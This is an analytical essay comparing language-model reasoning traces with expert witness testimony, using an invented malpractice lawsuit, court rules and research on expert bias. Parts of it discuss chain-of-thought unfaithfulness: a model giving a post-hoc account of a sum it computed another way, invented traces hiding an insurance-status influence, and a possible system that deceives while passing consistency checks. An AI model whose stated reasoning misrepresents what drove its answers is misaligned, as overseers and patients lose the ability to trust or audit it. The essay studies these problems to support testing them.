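# Cross-Examining Reasons: Model Reasoning Traces Compared with Accountable Expert Testimony

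## What an expert witness offers and what a reasoning trace is

Expert testimony is opinion evidence that a person with specialised knowledge gives in a legal proceeding, under oath and open to questioning by the other side. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates on the way to its answer. Both offer reasons to people, such as jurors, judges, patients and regulators, who have to rely on an opinion they lack the expertise to reach alone. American courts have been working out how to test experts' reasons for a century. Traces are only a few years old, yet many researchers already treat them as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought and estimated that 244 present it as a way to see how a model reaches its output. Among the medical papers,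 the count was 16 of 42.

An invented lawsuit illustrates the two kinds of reasons. A man has a chest X-ray in March, and the doctor who reads it finds nothing abnormal. Fourteen months later, another hospital discovers a tumour in his right lung. He sues the first doctor for malpractice, and his lawyer obtains two opinions on the March film. A paid radiologist writes that a nodule about 14 millimetres across was visible near the collarbone, that its edge was irregular, and that a competent reader would have ordered a CT scan. An AI diagnostic system processes the same image and produces a report with the same conclusion, along with a page of numbered reasoning about the nodule's position, size and irregular edge. A juror reading both could hardly tell the two sets of reasons apart.

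### The radiologist's route to the jury

Suppose that the patient and the doctor live in different states, so that the patient can sue in federal court. (Most malpractice suits stay in state courts, whose rules differ in detail.) Medical experts like the radiologist are common witnesses there. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) cites a 2002 survey of federal judges in which medical and mental health experts made up more than 40% of testifying experts. The radiologist can testify even though she has never met the patient, and lawyers often ask doctors to testify about people they have not examined. Because the lawyer hired her for the case, she must give the other side a full written report. A treating doctor who keeps to opinions formed during treatment need only provide a summary of the expected testimony.

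Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure specifies what that report must contain. She must prepare and sign it herself. It must give all the opinions she will express with "the basis and reasons for them", the facts or data she considered, and any exhibits she will use. It must also list her qualifications, her publications from the past ten years, the cases in which she has testified in the past four years, and her pay. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the patient's side must hand over the report at least 90 days before trial, and the defence then has 30 days to produce a rebuttal expert.

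This exchange is part of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant material. However, the rule protects drafts of the report and most communication between the radiologist and the lawyer. The exceptions are communications about her pay, the facts or data he gave her that she considered, and the assumptions he gave her that she relied on. If her first draft called the nodule "possibly visible" and the word "possibly" was removed after a telephone call, the defence will probably never see that draft. It receives a finished statement of her reasons, not a record of how she came to hold them.

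The defence may take her deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, recorded word for word, only after the report arrives. The defence pays her a reasonable fee for her time. Its lawyer can ask how long she looked at the film, whether she already knew when she first opened it that a tumour had turned up later, and which textbook supports her view of the edge. If the patient's side later learns that something material in the report or the deposition was wrong or incomplete, it must send a correction.

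The defence may also ask the judge to exclude her testimony altogether. *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* requires her to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls her must also show that, more likely than not, her knowledge will help the jury, her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to this case.

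Behind that wording stands *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision in a suit over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. Courts had until then mostly followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 ruling under which a method had to have won general acceptance in its field. A judge could more or less count heads. As the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) recounts, *Daubert* made judges examine reliability for themselves and gave them five flexible factors:

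- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards and controls govern its use
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

Two later decisions bear more directly on radiologists. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Court upheld the exclusion of experts whose studies did not support their conclusions, leaving an "analytical gap" that only their own say-so could fill. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the reliability check to experts who work from skill and experience, and required them to show the same intellectual rigour in court that their field demands. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can tell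 140 odours apart at a sniff. A judge may still ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation. Reading a chest film also involves a good deal of trained perception, and a radiologist has to support her claim to see a nodule by pointing to its place, size and edge, and explaining why those features call for a CT scan.

In *Adams v. LabCorp* (2014), a real case similar to hers, an expert reviewed Pap smear slides already knowing which patient's slides the lawsuit concerned. Professional guidelines called for a blinded review, with the disputed slides mixed in among others, and the trial court excluded the testimony. The appeals court reversed, leaving the jury to weigh the possible bias. It also remarked, as Wong and colleagues note, that the societies behind the guidelines had an interest in making such suits harder to bring. Our radiologist's testimony would probably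 be admitted despite the same objection.

The judge's check is therefore narrow. Admitting the expert's testimony does not mean the judge has found her opinion correct, and the defence's expert may pass the same test while holding the opposite view. The jury also weighs attacks on an expert's general honesty or her loyalty to the side that pays her. The judge should prevent overstatement, especially since Rule 702 was amended in 2023. The expert may give her opinion that a competent reader would have ordered the scan, but she should not claim that her chance of error is zero.

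At trial, the patient's lawyer takes the expert through her opinion in direct examination. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines her to test what she has told the jury. By now he knows her fee and has her report, her list of past cases and a transcript of her deposition, and he can read her words back to her if she departs from them. The Court in *Daubert* counted cross-examination among the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

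### How a model generates its reasons

The AI report cannot go through this sequence by itself. A model cannot take an oath or sit for a deposition, and Rule 702 is written for witnesses. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence is meant to narrow that gap. Understanding what the report's numbered reasoning is requires looking at how the software produces it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. A system that handles X-rays also converts the image into numbers. The network takes in the image, the instructions, the question and any text generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The trace is the text that accumulates as this repeats. The model then generates its answer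 in the same way.

A model receives an input *x*, generates a trace of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and then generates an answer *a*. It generates each token of the trace with probability P(*r*ₜ | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁), the probability of that token given the input and the trace so far. It generates the answer with probability P(*a* | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ). The answer can depend on the trace, but it can also depend directly on the input, and the formula does not require it to depend on the trace at all.

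A model's answer often does depend on its reasoning trace. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that 25 plus 144 is 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the three sides add up to 30. Once "13" is in the text, the later steps can use it. Breaking a problem into steps like this often helps models reach answers they would otherwise miss.

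The printed steps can still differ from the computation, because the network runs many operations in parallel to produce each token. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the square root of 144. A model might recall 12 as a memorised fact, calculate it, and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at once, while the trace shows a single route. Removing the printed step may well leave the answer unchanged, because the other routes remain. Barez and colleagues concede that much of the evidence about these parallel routes comes from smaller models and may not carry over neatly to larger ones.

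They cite a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, computed 36 + 59. The researchers found something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, working alongside other features that did the calculation. When asked how it got the result, the model generated a description of the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. This shows that a model can generate a fluent, conventional account of a sum that it did another way. It does not settle what traces are worth, because the description came after the answer, whereas a trace comes before the answer and can affect it. There is also some evidence that the wording of a trace can matter less than its length. On certain algorithmic tasks, models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers added filler such as rows of dots, which gave the network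 more room to compute but contained no reasons.

Anyone with sufficient access to a model can edit its trace and restart the model from the altered text, which is impossible with a human witness. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), written for the Canadian AI institute Amii, Alona Fyshe points out that the model cannot tell the altered reasoning from its own. If someone changes "irregular edge" to "smooth edge" and the AI report still calls for a CT scan, those words probably had little effect on the recommendation, whereas if the recommendation reverses, they did affect it.

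Even then the trace may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues call a trace causal if changing its steps changes the answer, and faithful only if it also discloses the other things that drove the answer. The irregular edge may have influenced the answer, but so may a hospital label in the corner of the image that the trace never mentions. The patient's lawyer may not even have the raw trace, which is the text the model generated. Some developers show users only a summarised trace, which is a rewritten version, and editing that summary tests nothing about the model's answer.

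### Three questions about any stated reason

A juror who hears the radiologist or reads the AI report may have several questions at once, and it helps to separate them.

Someone who asks whether a reason is good is asking for a justification, meaning reasons that show a conclusion to be right, whether or not they caused anyone to reach it. A person can check those reasons against the film and the medical literature without knowing where they came from.

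A stated reason is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually drove the answer. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly and also require a faithful trace to be sound reasoning. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing people with machines, because it allows that someone can report a bad reason accurately. Checking whether a reason was the real one requires evidence about the person or the model, such as what happens to the answer when one fact changes, because reading the film again will not reveal it.

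People are answerable for their reasons if they can be made to give them, held to them later, and penalised if they were false or careless. The radiologist's signature and oath make her answerable in this way. Her profession may also set standards for her testimony. Wong and colleagues counted more than thirty medical specialty societies that have issued ethical statements for members who testify.

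A reason can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose the nodule does have an irregular edge and did call for a CT scan, as the AI report states, but the model reached its conclusion because the film resembled cancer cases in its training data, and the textbook reasoning played no part. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case and acknowledge that some researchers see value in it, because a doctor can use the textbook explanation to verify the diagnosis. If no doctor has signed the report and the vendor has validly disclaimed responsibility for it, then nobody answers for the reason either, even though it is a good one.

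In another version of the case, the lawyer's assistant uploads the film under the file name "missed nodule", and the trace reads, "The file name refers to a missed nodule, so one is probably present." When someone renames the file and runs the system again, the finding disappears. The trace accurately described what drove the answer, but it gives no reason to think that the first doctor should have spotted something on the film, and there is still no one accountable for it.

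In the remaining combination, the witness's stated reason is neither good nor her real one, but she is still accountable for it. The radiologist swears that the nodule's edge was irregular, and the defence's expert enlarges the film and shows the jury that it is smooth. What actually persuaded her was the lawyer telling her, before she opened the file, where the tumour later appeared. She saw a nodule there because she was looking for one. She may sincerely believe her testimony, but her name is on the report, her answers are in the transcript, and for the next four years every expert report she signs for a federal case has to list this case.

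## The case for the human expert who answers for an opinion

The radiologist who swore to an irregular edge on a smooth nodule gave a bad reason, and it was not what had persuaded her. Anyone who thinks that human testimony gives outsiders more to check than a reasoning trace has to explain why reasons like hers are worth having. The best case for the expert does not assume that she knows her own mind. It goes as follows:

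1. An expert who gives a reason commits herself to it.
2. She then adjusts her conduct to fit the reasons she has given.
3. If a reason turns out to be false or careless, she pays a penalty.
4. Her reasons therefore tell outsiders something, even if she has little insight into what moved her.

Most of the support for the claims about commitment and conduct comes from philosophers. The claim about penalties concerns law and psychology, and it is weaker than a juror might think.

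### A reason as a guarantee

Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argued that when a speaker tells someone something, she openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view, because the speaker offers a guarantee as well as whatever evidence her words provide. One traditional account of testimony leaves out this guarantee. It treats a person's words as a sign of what she believes, so the listener needs a further reason to think her beliefs on the subject are true. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) defends a position similar to Moran's, on which a speaker who causes her listener to believe something false is also responsible for the listener's having relied on her.

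Peter Graham's review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the difference. A man who sees his friend get up, obviously to fetch another beer, has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the friend tells him so, the friend has also vouched for it, and the man may fairly complain if there is none. Similarly, the radiologist vouches for her claim when she tells the jury that the edge was irregular. She vouched for nothing by wincing at the March film, though an assistant who saw the wince could describe it to the jury.

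Moran distinguishes two ways a speaker can be sincere. She may believe what she says, or she may have the justification she presents herself as having. A lawyer, for example, may have an excellent argument for something he does not believe. The listener mainly needs the justification. The radiologist's guarantee therefore covers the claims that the edge was irregular and that an irregular edge calls for a CT scan. It does not obviously cover how she came to think so, and she could honour it in full without the jury learning what the lawyer in her case had told her.

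Jurors also cannot punish the person who gives them this guarantee, except by disbelieving her. Graham reads Moran as holding that listeners can benefit from sanctions that only others can impose. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but every driver who knows they enforce it has a reason to expect other cars to keep near it. Similarly, a juror can reason that the radiologist would hardly have risked complaints and sanctions unless she had a good argument. On this reading, the value of the guarantee depends on whether the sanctions are real. Moran says little about why people gain knowledge from what others tell them, and concentrates on what telling and believing involve.

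Graham accepts that people sometimes give assurances of this kind but doubts that all telling works this way. Small children tell their parents where their toys are without giving any assurance. People can also hedge an assertion, but Graham thinks they cannot hedge an assurance. The example of the children hardly applies to an expert witness, whose oath and signature make the assurance explicit. Hedging is more of a problem, because if the radiologist says only that the nodule was "probably" visible, she can be wrong without breaking her word.

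### Living up to a stated reason

A commitment helps outsiders only if the person keeps it. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that people generally do. He is replying to the equal-opacity argument, which holds that human decisions are as opaque as a machine's because people also make up reasons afterwards. Peters accepts that people often do this, but he argues that stated reasons also have a regulative function. A person who gives a reason takes on the social role of someone who has it, and then adjusts her behavior to fit that description. In his view, it is therefore a mistake to treat a stated reason purely as a report, which either matches something already in the mind or doesn't.

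Peters gives the example of a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant work experience. Suppose she really rejected him because she disliked his photograph. The next day an equally thin CV arrives from someone whose photograph she likes. If she invites that candidate to an interview, colleagues who heard her explanation will accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. She has learned since childhood to match her actions to her words, so she starts to screen for experience. This does not change why she rejected the first applicant, but experience now influences her decisions, and anyone who heard her reason can predict the next decision better than before.

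Some of the support comes from experiments that critics of introspection often cite. In choice-blindness studies, researchers ask people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly hand them the other photograph and ask why they chose it. Most people do not notice the switch and sincerely explain a choice they never made. When they later saw the same pairs again, they kept choosing the face they had defended. In another study, researchers led people to think they had endorsed the opposite of a policy statement they had rated favourably. Many accepted this, and the changed attitude persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

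Peters also argues that if people were routinely wrong about why they decide as they do, they would keep failing to live up to their explanations, and others would keep accusing them of inconsistency. Such accusations are fairly rare in everyday life, so Peters concludes that the explanations must be broadly reliable. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because in much professional work nobody compares people's explanations with their later decisions. A radiologist, for example, reads a great many films but explains her reasoning at length on very few.

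Peters expects regulation to work best where other people check a person's consistency, and mentions medicine and the courts. Litigation fits unusually well. Suppose that two years ago our radiologist testified for a defendant that a careful reader could easily miss a 14-millimetre nodule near the collarbone. The defence lawyer can find that case on the radiologist's list and look up the transcript, and the radiologist knows this when she writes her opinion. She will have to find a real difference between the two films or soften what she says.

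The machine in Peters's comparison consists of two programs, one that makes decisions and another that explains them from the outside. In one example, the first program predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the second may cite age for a prediction that depended on ethnicity. The error will persist until a programmer finds it, because the explanation has no effect on the program that decides. A person who cited age, by contrast, would come under pressure to start using it. Language models differ somewhat from Peters's machine because a reason in the trace can influence the answer that follows it, though without some further arrangement it does not influence the answer about the next patient's film.

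An expert's hunches may also come from sound training, even when she can no longer explain them. A trainee learns explicit rules for reading a film, applies them slowly under supervision, and with practice learns to see the answer at once. Her quick judgments developed from methods that other people had examined. Peters acknowledges that people absorb stereotypes and bad habits in the same way.

Peters concludes only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than a machine's. Regulation also makes a reason a better guide to what the radiologist will do next, while the jury wants to know about an opinion she already holds. The choice-blindness results both support and weaken the case for the expert, because participants became loyal to a choice that an experimenter had tricked them into accepting. Their explanations came to predict their behaviour without ever having been true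 of the original choice. Similarly, an expert who has talked herself into seeing irregular edges may go on seeing them consistently for years.

### What a false or careless reason costs

Perjury carries the heaviest penalty and is the hardest to prove against an opinion. Under American federal law, a witness who wilfully states something material that she does not believe can go to prison for up to five years. A prosecutor would have to prove what the radiologist believed about a shadow on a film. If she sincerely saw an irregular edge because the lawyer had told her where to look, she did not commit perjury, however careless she was.

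A person harmed by an expert's testimony usually cannot sue the expert. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), a man convicted of burglary sued the police officer who had testified about a partial thumbprint from the scene. The officer had told the court that no more than 50 to 100 people in Bloomington, Indiana, could have left it, and that the defendant was one of them. According to the lawsuit, the FBI and the state police considered the print too incomplete to be useful. The Supreme Court held, without deciding who was right, that witnesses are absolutely immune from damages under the federal civil rights statute for what they say at trial, even if they lie. The majority feared that witnesses who could be sued would stay away or shade their testimony, and relied on cross-examination and the threat of a perjury charge to keep them honest.

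English law used to protect expert witnesses from being sued even by their own clients, until the UK Supreme Court ended that protection in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). A drunk driver had hit Paul Jones on his motorcycle, and Sue Kaney, a psychologist working for Jones's side, found that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. After a telephone discussion with the other side's expert, she signed a joint statement saying that he did not have the disorder and describing him as deceitful. She later said that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed on the telephone and that she had felt under pressure to sign it. Jones settled for much less than he had hoped to win. The court ruled by five votes to two that he could sue her for negligence.

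American courts disagree about whether clients can sue their own experts. Courts in Pennsylvania and Louisiana have allowed it, and Washington's highest court has refused. Where clients can sue, experts have more reason to guard against errors that hurt the client than errors that help. The patient could claim damages if the radiologist carelessly weakened his case, but the first doctor could not claim any if the radiologist carelessly strengthened it.

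Professional bodies can discipline experts for their testimony even when courts will not. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended Donald Austin, a member, for six months over his testimony against another surgeon. Austin sued, and a federal appeals court sided with the association in 2001. Austin said the suspension had cut his income from testifying by about two-thirds.

A British case shows how far such discipline extends to honest mistakes. At Sally Clark's murder trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543. That is valid only if the deaths are independent, and two deaths in one family may share a cause. Clark spent more than three years in prison before an appeal court quashed her conviction. The General Medical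 Council, which licenses British doctors, struck Meadow off its register in 2005. The following year the Court of Appeal confirmed that the council could discipline doctors for their evidence, but a majority found that Meadow's good-faith errors fell short of serious professional misconduct.

The most likely penalty for an expert who is sincere but careless, then, is a damaged reputation. Lawyers can use an embarrassing transcript against her in later cases. But lawyers also do the hiring, and a witness who readily concedes a good point to the other side may lose work too.

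### When answering for a judgment improves it

Even reliable penalties might not make experts judge better. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and found that accountability reduces some biases and amplifies others. Hall, Frink and Buckley summarise the most important conditions in *An accountability account* (2015). Judgment typically improves when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. They try to anticipate objections to avoid looking foolish, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who learn only afterwards that they must account for a decision tend to justify or excuse it.

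It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and is entitled to an explanation. These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how timing and audience affected 325 people who gave their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a partner, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards, and the researchers scored these notes for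 complexity. A flat condemnation of the death penalty scored 1, while an answer that weighed the viewpoints of victims and criminals and settled on a qualified position scored 5.

People who knew their partner's politics shifted their own positions towards their partner's. Those who faced an unknown partner thought in more complex ways, provided they did so before taking a position. Once people had taken a position, having to answer for it led them mainly to justify it.

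An expert witness only partly meets the favourable conditions. The radiologist knows before she forms an opinion that she will have to defend it, and she does not know who the jurors will be. But she knows what the lawyer who hired her hopes to hear. By the time of her deposition she has signed her report, and she is under pressure to defend a fixed position to a questioner who wants her to fail. Tetlock's findings suggest that the deposition is more likely to harden her opinion than to improve it. The commitment behind the consistency that Peters describes can also make an expert stubborn.

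Courts do better in one respect, because a judge who applies *Daubert* asks mostly about an expert's methods. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) compares making people answer for how they reached a judgment with making them answer for whether it turned out well. In laboratory studies, people who answer for their methods usually produce better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen closer to 70% of the time. They are also less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent.

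Most participants in those studies, however, had to think hard about what they could defend because they did not know which methods their evaluators approved of. Professionals do know, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may simply conform, even to a defective practice. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) raise the same concern about intelligence analysts, who may put their effort into looking rigorous. Analysts scored on results, in turn, could pad their records with easy predictions. Expert witnesses are rarely scored even imperfectly. The tumour's later appearance, for example, does not settle whether a competent reader would have ordered a CT scan in March.

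### The pull of the side that pays

Opposing experts in real cases tend to favour the side that hired them. Being hired may change their opinions, but lawyers also choose experts who already favour their side. As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes, studies of actual cases cannot identify the reason. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two explanations by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about whom they were working for.

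In the experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two tests used to assess sex offenders, and 118 experts from 15 states signed up. About three weeks later, all but ten returned to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. His remarks were mild. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, he told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending, and he hinted that there might be more paid work later. The experts then scored the same three main files, taken from real past cases. Only four guessed that the consultation was a sham.

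One test, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, runs from 0 to 40 and leaves much to the scorer's judgment. On each of the three files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side made no difference.

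The researchers also compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, since jurors usually hear one of each. In 29% of pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary variation should produce in fewer than 3%. The bias was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which relies more on recorded facts such as age and past convictions, but gaps beyond normal error still appeared in 18 to 20% of pairings.

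Some experts showed no bias, as Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, but experts could not tell whether they were among them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that experts in follow-up surveys knew about allegiance in general but often failed to recognize their own. According to Pacific Standard, publicly employed experts suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones.

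An expert in this study could have defended a high or low score by citing facts from the file. She would probably not have cited the lawyer's briefing, even though random assignment shows that the briefing moved the average score. The experiment included no deposition or trial, so it leaves open whether experts who expected hostile questions would have scored more carefully. But it does show that 15 minutes with one side's lawyer can bias people who believe they are being objective, and real experts spend far longer with the lawyers who hire them.

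A more recent experiment found the bias in the choice of reasons. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each participant that they were working for the court, the defence, or the accessory prosecution, a role in which German law lets victims take part in a trial. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the accusation. But participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined it than those working for the accessory prosecution did. Half of the participants used a grid to check each piece of evidence against rival explanations, and this made no significant difference.

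Otzipka and Volbert recruited fewer than the 206 participants they had planned for, and more than half were still students, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Earlier experiments on credibility assessments have produced mixed results on whether a letter from one side is enough to bias the assessor. Still, if the result holds, two experts can reach the same conclusion and give the jury differently slanted accounts of the evidence for it.

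### Whether commitment is enough

The case for the expert can hold without heavy penalties. If the radiologist gave her reasons on the record and under her own name, the defence could compare them with the film, her past testimony and her answer when a lawyer changes one of the facts, even if nobody could prosecute, sue or discipline her. Her earlier words would limit what she could plausibly say next. Harsher penalties for error might even backfire, because a witness with more to lose has more reason to stick to her opinion once she has signed it.

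But an expert's reasons commit her to something only if contradicting them in a later case has consequences for her. These may be as mild as a jury disbelieving her or a lawyer calling someone else next time. Someone must also have a motive to look for contradictions and access to what she said before. The opposing lawyer in a lawsuit has both, but a patient who hears the same opinion in a consulting room usually has neither, so the expert's reasons are worth less to him.

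Under these conditions, jurors learn what the radiologist is prepared to defend and roughly how she would judge a similar film, but not what actually led her to her opinion. Murrie's experiment also gives them good reason to discount that opinion somewhat for bias toward whoever is paying her.

### Holding a model to its reasons

A language model that keeps no memory of past answers cannot regulate itself in the way Peters describes. Suppose that on Monday the model recommends a CT scan in a report because of an irregular edge. When it processes another patient's film on Tuesday, its input includes nothing from Monday unless someone adds it. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes an answer, have not changed either. It may well treat the two films consistently because the same weights process both, but generating Monday's reason did not contribute to that consistency. A hospital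 could include old reports in the input, which would give the system something like an expert's file of past testimony, but the model could still generate an answer that conflicts with the file.

Defenders of the model can reply that the regulation may happen outside it. A developer could collect the reasons in a system's reports and use altered films to check whether its answers depend on them. If the reports cite an irregular edge but smoothing it doesn't change the answers, the developer could train the next version either to give weight to the edge or to stop citing it. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, also publish documents describing how their models should behave. The maker of a diagnostic system could likewise publish the features that should lead it to recommend a scan, and outsiders could point out any report that departs from them. On Peters's account, upbringing, training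 and criticism also teach humans to live up to their reasons, so it is no great objection that the pressure on the model comes from other people.

This reply meets much of the difficulty, but it shifts the commitment to the company, which makes the promise and does the correcting. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's willingness to do both, and on what liability law can compel it to do. The radiologist also commits herself to a claim about one nodule on one film, which is more specific than the general rules in a specification. Retraining may also come too late for the patient whose report prompted it.

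Peters raises a further problem with making a machine conform to its explanations. People use complex systems because they are accurate, and that accuracy may come from patterns too intricate to capture in a short list of reasons. If the diagnostic system finds some tumours through features that no textbook describes, training it to follow the textbook could make it miss them. A hospital might sensibly choose the version that finds more tumours, but it would then have to warn its doctors that the reasons printed on the report don't indicate how the system will read the next film.

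## The case for the model that can be tested again and again

A hospital can find out how its diagnostic system will read a film by running the film, without relying on the reasons printed on the report. It can also run the same film five hundred times, or change one line of the patient's record and run it again. People who think a model gives outsiders more to check than an expert does can base their case on such tests. They can accept that the model makes no commitments and that its trace may describe its computation inaccurately, because the tests compare only inputs and verdicts.

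Nobody can test the radiologist this way. A lawyer can ask her whether she would have seen the nodule without knowing where the tumour later appeared, but she can only guess, and showing her the film again won't help because she remembers it. Researchers can slip disguised repeat cases into a doctor's workload, but only so many before she tires or notices. A model doesn't remember earlier runs, so it can't hold itself to the reasons it gave in them. But this also means that the first run can't influence the thousandth, and that the model has no signed report to defend.

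The argument is older than current language models. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argued that investigators can examine and question an algorithm's whole decision process, which makes it far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred. They added that these benefits "do not happen automatically" and depend on suitable legal requirements.

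### Thousands of answers for a few dollars

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether 17 models would treat a patient's pain differently if only race or sex changed. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, and presented them as eight patients: a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. Some prompts stated the patient's identity, while others only hinted at it with a name. They sent most of the models they reached through commercial services 3,120 requests per set-up, which cost between 7 cents and just under $7. They saved every exchange in full, so anyone with the files can recount the results.

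Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between one of these patients and a White man with the same condition. None showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The results on opioids were less precise, and in the smaller of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Repeated testing can therefore provide some evidence that a model is unbiased, as well as expose bias. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient did. Depending on that choice, the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

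### Trust through questioning

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, want this sort of probing to continue throughout a system's use. In an article for Warwick Business School, they call this interactive explainability. They argue that people cannot inspect one another's brains, and that the reasons people give are often confabulations, meaning sincere reasons that were not the real cause. People still trust each other because they challenge those reasons and watch for inconsistency over time.

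Chater and Myers suggest that users treat an AI system the same way. A user could change an assumption and see how the system responds, ask it to justify an answer, compare its answers to related questions, and confront it with its output from the day before. They accept that the parallel is limited, because humans share a cognitive architecture, so one person's justification gives another at least some clue to the reasoning behind it. Inferring a language model's reasoning from its justification is much less secure.

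They also warn that a capable system could pass all of these checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, or even be trying to deceive. For example, a diagnostic system that always underrated nodules in uninsured patients would be consistent. This warning makes it hard to accept Shen's (2022) bolder position in *Trust in AI* that interaction with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that understanding its inner workings is neither.

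Chater and Myers's list groups asking a model about a change with actually making the change. A user who asks the diagnostic system whether it would have recommended a CT scan for an insured patient gets more generated text, which may predict the system's behaviour badly. A tester can instead run an experiment by changing the record and running the system again, which shows what it recommends for an insured patient.

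The ethicist Hazem Zohny also makes a case for the printed reasoning. His *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* discusses AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients and plans their care over several visits. One part conducts the conversation, and another plans the care and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. Doctors rely heavily on intuition they cannot fully explain, and Zohny argues that AMIE lays out its reasoning more systematically than most of them do.

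In a blinded comparison using simulated patients, reviewers found that, depending on the visit, 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% of primary care doctors'. When asked which plan they would want for themselves or their family, the reviewers chose AMIE's in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest.

Zohny concedes that some of AMIE's reasoning may be after-the-fact justification, and suggests that its guideline citations may deserve more weight than its apparent deliberation. The argument therefore favours the machine as a source of justifications. It is also stronger in a clinic than in court, where Rule 26 already requires the radiologist to write down the basis for her opinion.

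### An invented test of 400 scans

Suppose the AI system in the lawsuit receives a short patient record with each film, including a line giving the patient's insurance status. The defence suspects that this line affects whether the system recommends a CT scan, so it hires a tester. The numbers in this example are invented.

She collects 400 chest films and runs each one twice, changing only whether the patient's record lists him as insured or uninsured. The verdict changes in 48 of the 400 pairs. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the software picks tokens partly at random. To find out how many, she runs identical prompts twice, using the insured record for a random half of the films and the uninsured record for the rest. The verdict changes in 16 pairs. She then reads the traces from the 48 pairs and finds that insurance comes up in 6.

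Excess influence = 48/400 − 16/400 = 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points

Disclosure rate = 6/48 = 12.5%

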